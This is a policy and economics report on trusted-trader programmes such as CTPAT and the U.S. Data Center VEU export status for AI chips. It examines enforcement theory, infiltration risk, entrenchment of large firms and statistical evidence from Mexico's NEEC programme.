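# Trusted-entity privileges for AI compute: evidence from customs trusted-trader programmes on compliance, security and entry

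## How trusted-trader and validated-end-user status work

A trusted-entity privilege is a lighter check or quicker permission that a government gives a firm because of who the firm is. The best-known examples are the trusted-trader programmes run by customs agencies. A company that moves goods across borders lets officials examine its security arrangements and keeps them up to a set standard. In return, officials open fewer of its containers and release its goods sooner. Export control, the body of law on what may leave a country, has a similar arrangement, which the United States extended in 2024 to data centres that house advanced AI chips. Most of the evidence comes from customs agencies, which have run these programmes since 2001, because the AI version has little record so far.

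The argument for trusted-trader status begins with a shortage of inspectors. Customs agencies cannot open every container, so they must judge which ones to check. *The Post-9/11 Global Framework for Cargo Security* (Peterson and Treat, 2008) describes how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, agencies collected shipment data before loading, ran it through rule-based software and focused on the cargo it flagged as risky. Officials can give firms they already know a lower risk ranking. Congress tried the alternative of checking everything with a 2007 law that required X-ray scanning of every sea container bound for the United States by 2012, but successive administrations have repeatedly postponed the requirement.

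### One importer's path through CTPAT

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) runs the American programme, the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT). Customs officials started it in November 2001, and Congress wrote it into law in 2006. The Government Accountability Office's *Supply Chain Security* (2026) put its membership at almost 11,000 firms in August 2025. Members include truckers, shipping lines and customs brokers as well as importers, and by the programme's own count they accounted for over half of American imports by value in fiscal year 2023.

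The U.S. Code requires a company applying to the Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT) to show a history of moving cargo in international trade, so a brand-new importer cannot join. The short application form covers contact details, the number of employees, years in business and the names of the company's officers, according to CBP's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Reinstatement; Customs-Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT)* (2026). CBP estimates 20 hours of work per application and about 770 applications a year.

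The harder part is the security profile, in which the company documents how it meets CBP's twelve minimum criteria. The company needs written procedures for container seals, background screening for new employees, physical barriers around its warehouses and regular tests of its computer networks. It also needs a written process for vetting its business partners. Much of the programme's reach comes from this vetting, because a customer has plenty of influence over a furniture factory in Vietnam, where CBP has no authority.

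One of CBP's supply chain security specialists then reads the file. The law calls for a background investigation and an extensive review of documents, which CBP must finish within 90 days where practicable. A company that passes becomes "certified", or tier 1, without a site visit.

Certification already brings a limited benefit. CBP's Automated Targeting System software gives each arriving shipment a risk score, which officers use to pick out cargo for closer inspection. For a tier 1 member, CBP may cut the score by at most 20 percent of the high-risk threshold, so the cut can bring a shipment below the threshold only if its original score was close to it. If the threshold were 100, for example, a score of 110 could fall to 90, but a score of 130 could fall only to 110.

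The next step is validation, which leads to tier 2. A specialist visits the company to check whether its paperwork is accurate, and the law extends these visits to appropriate foreign sites, which here would probably mean the factory. CBP should validate the company within a year of certification where practicable, and must revalidate it at least every four years. CBP's 2025 work plan provided for both virtual and physical visits. At tier 2, the 20 percent cap no longer applies. The company can expect fewer examinations, and when officers do select one of its containers, they may search it ahead of others.

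Tier 3, "exceeding", is for firms that do more than the minimum. CTPAT's *Best Practices Framework* (2021) requires an importer to complete validation with no corrective actions and to have at least one verified "best practice". The practice must have senior management's support, be innovative for a business of that type and size, and be documented, regularly tested and supported by evidence that a specialist has checked. CBP used to publish a catalogue of approved practices, but much of the 2006 catalogue became routine in the industry within three years, and CBP moved to this general test in 2017.

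Members also get dedicated lanes at land borders and faster unloading at seaports. GAO notes that officers may still examine any shipment for any reason they think necessary, whatever its score. CBP can withdraw some or all of the benefits if a member's security weakens, and it must suspend or expel a member that knowingly gives false information during validation. Members can appeal either decision.

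Outside the United States, trusted traders are usually called Authorised Economic Operators (AEOs). The model goes back to the SAFE Framework, a set of standards the World Customs Organization adopted in June 2005, under which customs agencies approve firms in advance based on their internal security. The framework also encourages countries to accept one another's approvals, and CBP has 19 arrangements for doing so, including one with the European Union.

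### Export licences for AI chips, and approval of the buyer

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer abroad. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues these licences for goods that have both civilian and military uses. BIS brought advanced computing chips under this system in October 2022 and extended the controls to more countries a year later. It sorts the chips mainly by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of calculations a chip can do each second multiplied by the number of bits in each calculation.

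Of the inputs to advanced AI, chips are the easiest to stop at a border. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised processors running for weeks or months. Algorithms and data can be sent as files, but processors are physical objects with serial numbers, and very few firms supply the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, and one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most advanced. A government with influence over those firms can largely decide who builds large data centres, but its control is incomplete. Chips are small and valuable enough to smuggle, and a customer can rent computing power over the internet from a data centre on another continent, so knowing where a chip is does not show who is using it.

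Licensing each shipment separately is slow when a single data centre may take many deliveries. Validated end user (VEU) status replaces those separate decisions with one decision about the buyer. BIS had used VEU status for some years for buyers in China and India before it created Data Center VEU in the autumn of 2024. BIS's *Commerce Updates Validated End User (VEU) Program for Eligible Data Centers* (2024) presents the change as an exchange in which operators meet strict requirements up front and exporters can then ship to them under a general authorisation.

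BIS's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* (2024) sets out the procedure in the export regulations. The buyer, or an exporter on its behalf, sends BIS a request listing the items it wants. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy reviews the buyer's record of appropriate use, its past compliance with American export controls, its dealings with other companies and its ability to prevent diversion and misuse of its computing resources. Diversion means controlled goods reaching a buyer or use that the rules forbid. The committee also considers the export controls of the buyer's government. If the request is approved, BIS adds the buyer's name and sites to the regulations. A refused buyer can still apply for ordinary licences.

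An operator approved under Data Center VEU must report twice a year on its stock of chips, when they arrived, how it is using the computing power, who its customers are and what they use that power for. It must also let American officials review its records on site. It may use the chips only at its own authorised facilities and may not pass them to another company in the same country. The programme is open to operators in any country where the chips need a licence, except those on an American list of countries under arms embargo, which includes China.

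Validated-end-user status resembles CTPAT but removes a different kind of check. Customs officers can lower a firm's risk score and still inspect its next container when it reaches an American port. Export officials have only one good chance to check the chips, before they leave the country. After that, the government depends on reports and visits to a foreign site, while the chips stay useful for years and the operator's customers change. Evidence from customs programmes is therefore an imperfect guide to how much the government can monitor after granting the status, and probably makes that oversight look stronger than it is.

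### Privileges by vetting and privileges by category

Officials vet each company before granting it CTPAT or VEU status, and can refuse it. Governments also give privileges to whole categories of firms, such as those headquartered in an allied country.

A customs rule that takes effect on 5 January 2027 sets different requirements for foreign and American importers. Newsroom America's *CBP to Require CTPAT Validation for Foreign Importers of Record* (2026) reports that a foreign company will need CTPAT validation before it can bring goods into the American market on its own behalf. Without it, the company must use a customs broker that has itself been validated. An American importer needs no validation if citizens or permanent residents own at least 51 percent of it, or if it directly owns significant American real estate free of debt. An American firm with a badly run warehouse can therefore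 enter its own goods, while a foreign firm with an excellent one must first wait for CBP to inspect it. For foreign importers, the rule turns CTPAT status from a perk into something close to a condition of entry. The Airforwarders Association, which represents freight forwarders, has asked CBP to delay the rule until July 2027, warning of higher costs, according to STAT Times' *AfA urges CBP to delay new foreign importer rules* (2026).

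Granting status by category, such as a firm's ownership or headquarters location, takes much less staff time than vetting each firm. CTPAT, which vets its members, had 157 staff in July 2025, or about one for every 70 members. But a firm's category doesn't show how good its security is, and the firm can't lose that category by behaving badly, which removes the main reason to expect the privilege to improve anyone's conduct. A programme can also screen firms by category and then vet those that qualify. Under the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has since rescinded, only companies with headquarters in the United States or a short list of allied countries could apply for the most generous data-centre status, and those companies then had to pass vetting.

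### Three things "safety" can mean

Supporters of trusted status for AI data centres say that it would make AI safer, and they can have quite different things in mind.

They often mean keeping chips away from forbidden users. This is the oldest aim of export control and the closest to what customs programmes do. It covers remote customers as well as stolen or resold hardware.

They may instead mean protection against theft. A trained model is a file of numbers, its weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without needing the chips that trained it. A data centre can account for every processor and still have the weights stolen by a hacker or a dishonest employee. The physical and computer security that BIS asks of approved data centres is relevant to this risk.

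The remaining sense concerns the approved firm itself, which might train a system that helps people build weapons or break into networks, release it after poor testing, or lose control of it. Operators must describe how they use their computing power, and the regulations bar certain uses, chiefly to do with weapons, but BIS's section on VEU status sets no standard for how a firm tests or releases its own models. An operator could pass every check in that section and still be reckless with its models. Large AI developers are natural candidates for trusted status because they have the staff and money to guard chips and weights well, but they are also the firms whose own conduct matters most.

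### Capture and entrenchment

People often conflate two objections to trusted status, regulatory capture and entrenchment, probably because both raise suspicions about large established firms. Regulatory capture means that rules come to serve the firms they regulate instead of the public. Entrenchment means that a rule makes it harder for smaller or newer firms to compete with established ones, whether or not anyone intended it.

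CTPAT's requirement of a shipping history shows how entrenchment can happen without anyone behaving improperly. A track record is reasonable evidence of reliability, but new firms don't have one. The VEU committee's consideration of a buyer's past use and compliance puts young cloud companies at a similar disadvantage. Capture can also occur without entrenchment. If CBP were lenient with members that broke the rules, small trucking firms would benefit along with large ones, and the public would bear the risk. The law requires CBP to consult an advisory committee of trade representatives on some of the membership requirements, which gives industry a channel for influence. Consultation alone isn't evidence of capture, because officials need to hear from shippers to write workable rules. Evidence of capture has to come from who shaped a rule and how officials treat breaches of it, whereas evidence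 of entrenchment comes from costs, membership lists and market shares.

### What the evidence has to answer

A low rate of recorded incidents among members doesn't show that trusted-trader status makes firms behave better. GAO found that about 4 percent of CTPAT members had a recorded security incident in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. But careful firms are more likely to apply, and CBP turns some careless ones away, so members could have few incidents even if joining changed nothing. A more serious problem is that officials inspect members less, so recorded violations would fall whether members had reformed or were just searched less. A convincing study would compare members with similar firms outside the programme, or with the same firms before they joined, and would need a way to detect violations that doesn't depend on the inspections the status reduces.

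A programme has to exclude some firms, because membership would not help inspectors decide which firms to check if every firm were admitted. Exclusion becomes a drawback when a firm is as secure as the members but is kept out because it lacks the money, track record or nationality to qualify.

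## What economic theory predicts about lighter checks for approved firms

Economists were studying lighter checks for well-behaved firms more than a decade before CTPAT began. They started by trying to explain why firms obeyed US pollution rules much of the time, even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursued the violations it found and the expected penalty was small compared with the cost of cleaning up. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington proposed an explanation he called enforcement leverage.

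### Deterrence when inspections are rare

In Harrington's model, a regulator sorts firms into two groups. It inspects the first group rarely and fines violations lightly, and it inspects the second often and fines violations heavily. A firm caught breaking the rules in the first group moves to the second, and a firm found complying in the second has some chance of moving back. Because a firm in the first group risks demotion as well as a fine, a regulator with few inspectors and a legal cap on fines can get more compliance than the fines alone would produce.

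Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 Purdue University students, who chose each period whether to comply. Students in the light group faced a 20 percent chance of inspection and a fine of 50 experimental dollars for violating, while those in the heavy group faced a 50 percent chance and a fine of 300. In one version, complying cost 200 a period, and a student in the heavy group who was inspected and found complying had a 90 percent chance of returning to the light group. The expected fine for violating in the heavy group was 150, less than the cost of complying, so a student who considered only the current period would violate. A student who looked further ahead would comply to return to the light group, where the expected fine for violating was only 10 a period. By the paper's formula,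 a student who starts in the heavy group has a long-run cost of about 877 if they comply there and violate in the light group, compared with 1,500 if they always violate.

In Harrington's model, firms with very low compliance costs always obey and firms with very high costs never do. Firms in between obey while inspectors are watching them closely and cheat once they have earned the regulator's trust. The students behaved roughly as the model predicts, though less sharply. They complied 63 percent of the time in the heavy group and 11 percent in the light group. The 11 percent is the worrying figure for trusted-trader schemes, because approved firms correspond to the light group.

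Customs programmes do have something that Harrington's light group lacks. Faster clearance is worth having even to a firm that never cheats, so an approved firm has more to lose. A simplified condition, which leaves out the movement between groups, brings this in. A firm complies if

p(F + qL) ≥ c

where p is the chance of inspection, F the fine, L the value of the status, q the chance that a firm loses the status after officials catch it, and c the cost of complying.

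If compliance costs c = 10, the fine is F = 50 and no status is at stake, officials have to inspect 20 percent of the time, because 20 percent of 50 is 10. If they cut inspections to 5 percent, the total loss must reach 200. The fine supplies 50, so the expected loss from demotion, qL, must reach 150. At 1 percent, the total must reach 1,000 and qL must reach 950. Cutting inspections from 5 to 1 percent therefore multiplies the required qL by more than six. The Purdue students' conduct fits the same condition. A place in the light group was worth about 250 to a student with a compliance cost of 200, and demotion was certain if the student was caught, but the expected loss was only 20 percent of (50 + 250), or 60.

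When the status is valuable, L is large and can make up for very few inspections, provided that q is not close to zero. Suppose the status is worth 10,000 to a big company. At 5 percent inspection, the company complies if it expects at least a 1.5 percent chance of losing the status when caught. At 1 percent inspection, that chance must be at least 9.5 percent. An ordinary importer would readily expect chances that high, but a company that the government can't easily do without may not. If suspending it would hold up a large share of a country's imports, or leave public agencies without the data centres they rent, officials will look for a gentler remedy, and the company knows that. If q is zero, only the fine matters, and it would have to be 200 at 5 percent inspection or 1,000 at 1 percent. CBP's record of suspending companies is the obvious guide to what q has been.

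Shimshack and Ward (2018) argue that the threat of penalties costs a regulator little to maintain against firms that seldom break the rules, because the regulator seldom has to carry it out. Against frequent violators, the regulator must keep imposing costly penalties to stay believable. Trusted status therefore suits careful firms, while a large member with repeated breaches is about the most expensive enforcement problem a programme can have.

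For AI data centres abroad, q may be lower still. *The Economics of Corporate Liability and Enforcement* (Auriol, Hjelmeng and Søreide, 2021) analyses why governments are reluctant to punish firms whose crimes do their harm in other countries. A state that hosts a data centre could be similarly reluctant if chips leaked to a third country, because Washington would regard itself as the injured party and punishing the firm would risk an investment the host had worked to attract.

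Approval can also reduce the fine, F. Regulators often give discounts on penalties to companies that run compliance programmes or report themselves. Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2025) show that where deterrence is already weak and misconduct pays, such discounts can increase the harm to society by making misconduct more profitable. In the example above, halving the fine for approved firms raises the required qL at 5 percent inspection only from 150 to 175. But for a company that is safe from suspension, the fine is the only deterrent, so halving it halves the deterrence.

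Bakshi and Gans (2010), in *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain*, built a model of CTPAT. CBP first sets its inspection and audit rates, trading firms then decide whether to join, and terrorists finally pick a container to infiltrate. A firm that joins can shirk by taking the lighter inspections and skipping the security spending, and in the model every member with any real compliance cost shirks unless CBP audits. The member hardest to keep honest has compliance costs as large as the benefit of membership. If an audit catches it shirking, it loses the benefit and pays a penalty of m times the benefit. It stays honest only if the audit rate times (1 + m) is at least one, so the best audit rate is the lowest one that meets this condition, 1/(1 + m).

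If the penalty equals the benefit of joining, CBP has to audit half of its members every year. When Bakshi and Gans wrote, CBP planned to revalidate members every three years, which would be enough only if the penalty were twice the benefit. The current legal minimum of once every four years would require a penalty of three times the benefit. Bakshi and Gans concede that their audit rate may be too high, because they count reduced inspection as the only benefit of joining. It may also be too low, because they assume random audits, and a member that can guess roughly when a specialist is due has less reason to comply between visits.

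Compliance also depends on whether audits cover past conduct. Cason and Gangadharan describe work by Alm and colleagues (1993) on tax-style audit rules. When detected cheating led only to checks on future returns, people could cheat until an audit caught them and then report honestly for two periods. Checks on earlier years removed that option and produced more compliance. Customs officers have little to re-examine once a container is empty. Data centres could be required to keep customer and usage records for years, so audits of AI compute might deter more cheating than equally frequent audits of freight, provided the records are accurate.

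Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, shows that Harrington's result relies on firms being identical and on the regulator knowing their costs, and does not necessarily hold without those assumptions. *Regulatory Dealing* gives a different solution to the original puzzle, in which the agency tolerates violations in some places to obtain more compliance in others. If customs officials bargain in that way, a low number of suspensions would not by itself prove weak enforcement. The field evidence that Cason and Gangadharan cite gives Harrington modest support. Helland (1998) found that American pulp and paper mills faced one or two quarters of more frequent inspection after a violation. Eckert (2004) found that inspecting Canadian petroleum storage sites deterred later violations, but only slightly.

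### Targeting, and smugglers who know the rules

A trusted-trader programme can help officers find more bad shipments without changing any firm's conduct, because it lets them inspect riskier firms more often. Suppose 100,000 shipments arrive in a year and officers can open 10,000 of them. Approved firms send 60,000, of which 0.1 percent (60) are bad. Other firms send 40,000, of which 1 percent (400) are bad. If officers open 10 percent of shipments from both groups, they find 46 of the 460 bad ones. If they instead open only 1 percent of approved firms' shipments, that takes 600 inspections and leaves 9,400 for the other firms, enough to open 23.5 percent of their shipments. They then find about 95 bad shipments, twice as many with the same staff.

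This calculation holds only if smugglers don't switch firms. A smuggler who moves a shipment from an ordinary firm to an approved one cuts the chance of discovery from 23.5 percent to 1 percent. A front company can apply for approved status, a gang can buy a company that already has it, or a smuggler can pay a warehouse worker at a legitimate approved firm. If about 216 of the 400 bad shipments move, officers find 46, the same number as under uniform checks. If more move, the tiered system does worse than uniform checks, and if all 400 move, officers find fewer than five. At the break-even point, approved firms carry 276 of the 460 bad shipments, or 60 percent. That is also their share of all shipments, so approved status no longer helps an inspector identify bad ones.

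*Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) makes the classic argument of this kind, about airports. It examined a system that chose passengers for a closer search if they fitted a secret profile. The secrecy gave little protection, because people notice when staff search them more closely. A terrorist group could send its members on harmless flights, see which of them avoided the closer search, and use those members for the attack. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a closer search catches an attacker 75 percent of the time and the standard check 25 percent. An airport that closely searches 8 percent of passengers at random then catches 29 percent of attackers. An airport that chooses 6 percent of passengers by profile and 2 percent at random catches 26 percent of attackers who know they don't fit the profile. In computer simulations, the profile did worse than random selection once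 an attacker had made four trial flights without a closer search, and was useless after six.

The three-point gap is small mostly because the standard check accounts for nearly all detections at both airports. The gap could be far larger in trade, where a low-risk shipment may get no physical inspection. An approved trader also doesn't need trial runs to learn its status, because the customs agency tells it. Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gümüş (2022), in *Securing Containerized Supply Chain through Public and Private Partnership*, note that the European Commission has a page where anyone can look up whether a company is an AEO.

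Random checks are the usual answer. *Randomness at Airport Security* (Schneier on Security, 2007) reports that officials at Los Angeles International Airport took up the idea in 2007. In the shipments example, suppose officers open a random 5 percent of approved shipments instead of 1 percent, which leaves enough inspections for 17.5 percent of the rest. If smugglers stay put, officers find 73 bad shipments, down from 95 under the 1 percent regime. If every smuggler moves into the approved group, they find 23, up from fewer than five. The break-even point stays at 216 however officers split their time, because it depends only on where the bad shipments are. Random checks therefore don't make infiltration any less likely to turn the tiers into a mistake, but they limit the harm when it does. They also let officials see it happening, since a random sample of approved shipments is the only unbiased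 measure of how many are bad.

Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, thought that the Carnival Booth argument also left out the possibility that attackers lose heart. They considered a terrorist who will attack only with at least a 25 percent chance of success. The standard check catches him 20 percent of the time and the closer search 85 percent, and the profile has a 60 percent chance of marking him for the closer search. If he doesn't test the system, his overall chance of success is 41 percent, so he attacks. If he does test it, 60 percent of the time he learns that the profile has marked him and gives up. The other 40 percent of the time he attacks with an 80 percent chance of success, so the risk of a successful attack falls to 32 percent. Applying for trusted status could discourage a front company in the same way. This probably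 works better against terrorists, who may get only one attempt, than against people who smuggle for money and can write off a lost shipment.

Martonosi and Barnett also found that improving the check everybody goes through may reduce the risk more than an equal improvement in either the profile or the closer search, because the other two affect only some attackers. Figures in Carnival Booth support this. Raising the catch rate of the standard check from 25 to 40 percent lifts the random airport's overall catch rate from 29 to almost 43 percent, a much larger change than the three points either way from the profile. For AI chips, this would favour a modest check on every processor, whoever owns it, over an elaborate ranking of buyers.

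Theory allows for lower inspection rates for members even when smugglers choose their route. In Bakshi and Gans's model, CBP does best when all the containers that terrorists might target are equally attractive to them, because otherwise it could gain by moving effort towards the more attractive ones. Certification alone therefore doesn't justify fewer inspections, but CBP can inspect a member's containers less often to the extent that the member's own security has made them harder to tamper with.

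Nikoofal and colleagues give a formula for the lowest inspection rate that keeps an infiltrator away from a firm. If inspections never miss anything, the rate is 1 − (security ÷ stakes), where the stakes are the firm's risk factor times its yearly volume times the national loss from a successful attack. A firm with security worth 4 and stakes of 10 needs a 60 percent rate. If its security reached 10, it would need no inspections, which is the model's condition for an inspection-free lane. If it doubled its volume and kept its security at 4, it would need an 80 percent rate. Large shippers are attractive places to hide things, so in this model size on its own is a reason for more checks, and a big firm gets the same inspection rate as a small one only by spending more on security. Someone designing tiers for AI companies might easily assume instead that size justifies fewer checks.

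### Who can afford to join

Whether a firm gains from joining depends heavily on its size. If the status has a fixed cost of K a year and saves s per shipment, a firm gains only if it ships more than K/s times a year. At the inspection rates above, 1 percent for members and 23.5 percent for outsiders, a member saves $45 a shipment on average if each inspection costs $200 in delay and fees. If the status costs $90,000 a year, the threshold is 2,000 shipments. An importer with 20,000 shipments a year would save $900,000 by joining, while one with 500 would save only $22,500, much less than the status costs.

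Nikoofal and colleagues derive essentially the same condition, in which s is the difference in inspection rates multiplied by the waiting time and by the cost of delay. They also count a lower risk of losses from infiltration as a benefit, which can make joining worthwhile for a firm that ships little. The threshold varies a lot with the goods. In their worked example, an hour's delay costs $6 for an ordinary twenty-foot container and $60 for a perishable one, so a fruit importer would break even at a tenth of the volume. Advanced chips lose value quickly while they wait, so data-centre operators probably have a high s too, but they probably also have a high K.

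This calculation depends most on how much of the cost is fixed. Nikoofal and colleagues assume that every firm pays the same amount. In Bakshi and Gans's model, each firm has its own cost per container, and if most of the expense is of that kind (a better seal on each box, say), the size threshold largely disappears. Theory can't settle how much is fixed, so the relevant evidence is what firms report spending on certification. Officials also have some control over K, since they choose the standard. *Espionage and the Optimal Standard of the Customs-Trade Partnership against Terrorism* (2017) models a government that sets the standard to minimise congestion rather than to maximise security.

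Small firms can end up worse off than if the programme didn't exist. Before the tiers, everyone in the example faced a 10 percent inspection rate, which cost $20 a shipment. Afterwards, the importer with 500 shipments faces a 23.5 percent rate and pays $47 a shipment, or $13,500 more a year, although its conduct hasn't changed. The importer with 20,000 shipments pays $6.50 a shipment, including the $90,000 spread across its shipments, and saves $270,000 a year. Bakshi and Gans find that CBP may have reason to inspect some outsiders more than security requires, because the added delay pushes firms to join.

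Nikoofal and colleagues find instead that non-members can gain from a programme, because inspecting members less shortens the queue for everyone. The results differ because of how the agency uses the time it saves. Non-members lose if officers spend it searching them harder, but may gain if officers let the queue shrink. In both models, more inspection capacity makes membership less attractive because there is less delay to avoid. Quicker decisions on ordinary chip licences would presumably make VEU status worth less for the same reason.

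A large firm might push for such a scheme because of these effects. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, analysed an industry with one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. When the fringe's costs rise, the small firms produce less, the price goes up, and the dominant firm earns more on each unit. It profits as long as the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Unlike a firm that starts a price war, it doesn't have to lose money first, and it gains even if its rivals stay in business. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which can shut out rivals and cost the dominant firm almost nothing.

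Their condition depends on how customers and small firms react to prices. Suppose the dominant firm has half the market, and a 1 percent rise in price cuts total demand by 1 percent and raises the small firms' output by 2 percent. A rule that adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by about $5, so the dominant firm gains if the rule costs it less than $5 a unit. In the importer example, the dominant firm gains even more because its own cost per shipment falls.

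The extra inspections add a cost to every shipment, and Salop and Scheffman's formula covers costs of this kind. The certification fee K doesn't change the cost of the next shipment, so it affects prices only by driving some small firms out or discouraging new ones from starting. *Raising Rivals' Fixed Costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, examines fixed costs because earlier theory had concentrated on variable ones.

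George Stigler, a Chicago economist who later won the Nobel prize, had already asked why governments would pass rules of this sort. He and Claire Friedland had looked for evidence that regulating electricity companies lowered prices for consumers and found none (ProMarket, 2022). His 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation" treated regulation as something with a supply and a demand, where some of the demand comes from existing firms that want rules to hold back their competitors. His central thesis was that an industry generally acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, 2018).

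The importer example shows why the politics might work as Stigler's thesis predicts. The large importer has $270,000 a year at stake in the tiers and can afford a lobbyist. Twenty importers of 500 shipments each would together lose as much, but each has only $13,500 at stake, hardly enough to justify lobbying. However, the thesis can be made to fit almost any rule, because nearly every rule benefits someone, and a firm that gains from a rule did not necessarily write it. Congress and customs officials had an obvious public reason for trusted-trader programmes after September 2001.

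There is also a good case that certification helps newcomers. Customers and officials can't see how careful an unknown company is, so they judge it by size and age. A certificate from a government that has examined the company gives it evidence to show them. This works only if certification costs careful firms less than careless ones, which it often will, because careful firms already do most of what the standard requires. If a careful importer needs to spend only $20,000 more a year, its threshold for joining drops from 2,000 shipments to about 440. Among importers with 500 shipments, only the careful ones then join, so the status distinguishes firms that looked alike before. Public recognition seems to matter to firms in practice. Cason and Gangadharan cite Arora and Gangopadhyay (1995) on its importance to the success of voluntary environmental programmes.

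The argument holds only if a new firm can meet the criteria. A company in its first year can install fences, use seals, check its staff and keep truthful logs, but it won't have the shipping history that CTPAT requires.

The advantage that keeps members honest, L, is the same one outsiders lack, and good design can reduce this conflict but probably not remove it. A status with no real benefits would not entrench members, but it would not deter violations either. Generous benefits strengthen the incentive to behave but widen the gap between members and other firms. That gap puts the people who run a programme under pressure to admit more firms, and each weak firm they admit makes the status less useful to inspectors.

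### What the data should show

If deterrence works, random checks should find violations less often once firms have joined, and members that commit serious breaches should lose their status whatever their size. If large members keep their status after breaches that cost small members theirs, then q is low for the members where it matters most, and violations should be more common among large members than we would expect from their security budgets. If firms can predict when audits will happen, lapses should be more common in the years just after a visit.

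If targeting works, the share of approved shipments that fail random inspections should start well below the share for other shipments and stay there. Infiltration would gradually raise the share for approved shipments. Total seizures are a poor measure of targeting because they also rise when officers get better tips or more scanners.

If joining has high fixed costs, members should be noticeably larger than the average trader, few firms should join below some trade volume, and small firms should join quickly if an agency offers a cheaper route. If the agency uses the time it saves to check non-members, their inspection rate should rise. Otherwise, queues should shorten. If the programme entrenches established firms, their market share should grow faster after it begins in the trades it covers than in comparable trades it doesn't.

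Capture is harder to detect, because established firms would support a sound programme as well as a self-serving one. Their position on the details is better evidence, since a firm that wants protection will favour criteria that newcomers can't meet, such as long records, minimum size or nationality, and will oppose cheap routes to approval for small firms. If certification helps unknown companies prove themselves, new and small firms should be applying early and winning customers after approval.

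## Statistical studies of what approved status does to inspections and trade

Economists have tested some of these predictions with customs records, which list every declared shipment. Customs agencies don't assign approved status at random, so economists rely on quasi-experiments, in which some firms happen to get the status earlier than similar firms. The usual method is difference-in-differences. If certified firms' exports grew 10 percent after they joined, and similar uncertified firms' exports grew 6 percent over the same period, the estimated effect of the status is 4 percentage points. This assumes that both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, which is a strong assumption when firms choose whether to apply. Most of these studies measure trade, because customs agencies record all legal trade but only the smuggling they catch.

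### Mexico's two levels of approval

*Trust No One?* (Carballo, Schaur and Volpe Martincus, 2016) is the most detailed study, and covers a Mexican trusted-trader programme known by its Spanish initials, NEEC. Mexico's customs agency approved the first NEEC firm in March 2012 and had approved more than 400 by 2014. These firms were about 1.4 percent of Mexico's exporters but accounted for 40 percent of its exports. Applicants needed three years of trading history, a good tax record, and secure premises, trucks and staff procedures. Officials visited their sites before deciding.

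Mexico had introduced a lesser status, Compañía Certificada (CC), in 2002. A firm could qualify on import volume alone, roughly $20 million in six months, without meeting any security standard. CC firms had fewer inspections and quicker clearance than ordinary exporters, though the NEEC benefits were greater. About 97 percent of NEEC firms had held CC status first, so Carballo and colleagues mainly compared firms that moved up to NEEC with firms that stayed in CC. This is much fairer than a comparison with all exporters, since the average NEEC firm exported $334 million in 2014, the average CC firm $179 million and the average exporter less than $12 million. The study therefore measures the effect of moving from CC to NEEC status.

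Carballo and colleagues grouped every Mexican export transaction from 2009 to 2014 into flows, each made up of one firm's yearly sales of one product to one country. Firm-year fixed effects in their model control for anything that affected all of a firm's exports in a given year, such as a new factory or a better manager. A second set of controls does the same for anything that affected all sales of a product to a country in that year, such as a boom in American demand for car parts.

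Firm-year fixed effects would normally remove the effect of certification too, since the agency certifies whole firms. Carballo and colleagues avoided this problem by using the date each firm joined NEEC. If a firm joined in July, the products it shipped after that went out under NEEC rules, while a product it had shipped only in February did not. This let them compare the two kinds of trade flow within the same firm and year.

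### The size of the export gain

The main estimate, 0.549 on a logarithmic scale, converts to 73 percent. Carballo and colleagues interpret this as a growth rate 73 percent higher, which does not mean that certified firms' exports rose by 73 percent. The average flow grew 3.8 percent in 2014, and a rate 73 percent higher than that is about 6.6 percent, a gain of 2.8 percentage points. When they gave large flows more weight, the gain fell to 1.8 points. The Inter-American Development Bank (IDB), which published the study, quotes the range of 1.8 to 2.8 points.

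However, the model does not fit this interpretation well. It relates the change in the logarithm of a flow to the change in its status, so 0.549 would normally mean that exports were 73 percent higher. Mexico's totals make that hard to believe. Firms with either status made 74.8 percent of exports in 2011 and 74.5 percent in 2014. If NEEC had raised its members' exports by 73 percent, the share without it would have fallen to about 69 percent by 2014, for no obvious reason. The figure of 2.8 points is more believable, but it depends on a conversion that the model doesn't really support.

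The estimate also varies a lot with the control variables used. The table converts each result from Carballo and colleagues in the usual way.

| Comparison | Estimate | Implied rise in exports |
|---|---|---|
| No further controls | 0.132 | 14% |
| Controls for product and destination in each year | 0.202 | 22% |
| Firm-year fixed effects | 0.500 | 65% |
| Both sets of controls (main estimate) | 0.549 | 73% |
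| Both sets, with large flows given more weight | 0.365 | 44% |
| Half-year data, same firm, product and destination within a year | 0.136 | 15% |

Adding firm-year fixed effects makes the estimate almost four times as large. If the estimate were inflated because stronger firms are more likely to join, controlling for a firm's general strength should shrink it.

A flaw in the comparison might explain the increase. Suppose a firm joins in July 2012 and sells brake pads to Texas all year, but its customer in Chile stops ordering in March. Texas counts as a certified flow and Chile doesn't, because the Chilean orders ended before the firm joined. Chile's total for 2012 covers only a few months, so the certified flow looks better even if certification achieved nothing. If the Chilean customer comes back in 2013, that flow becomes certified and its recovery also counts as a gain. Carballo and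 colleagues mention part-year effects and don't consider them a serious problem, since most of their exporters are large and sell continuously. But a firm that shipped every product to every destination all year would have no uncertified flows in the year it joined, so the estimate depends on flows that stopped or were occasional. The half-year comparison, which follows the same product to the same country within one year, should be less affected, and it gives one of the lowest estimates.

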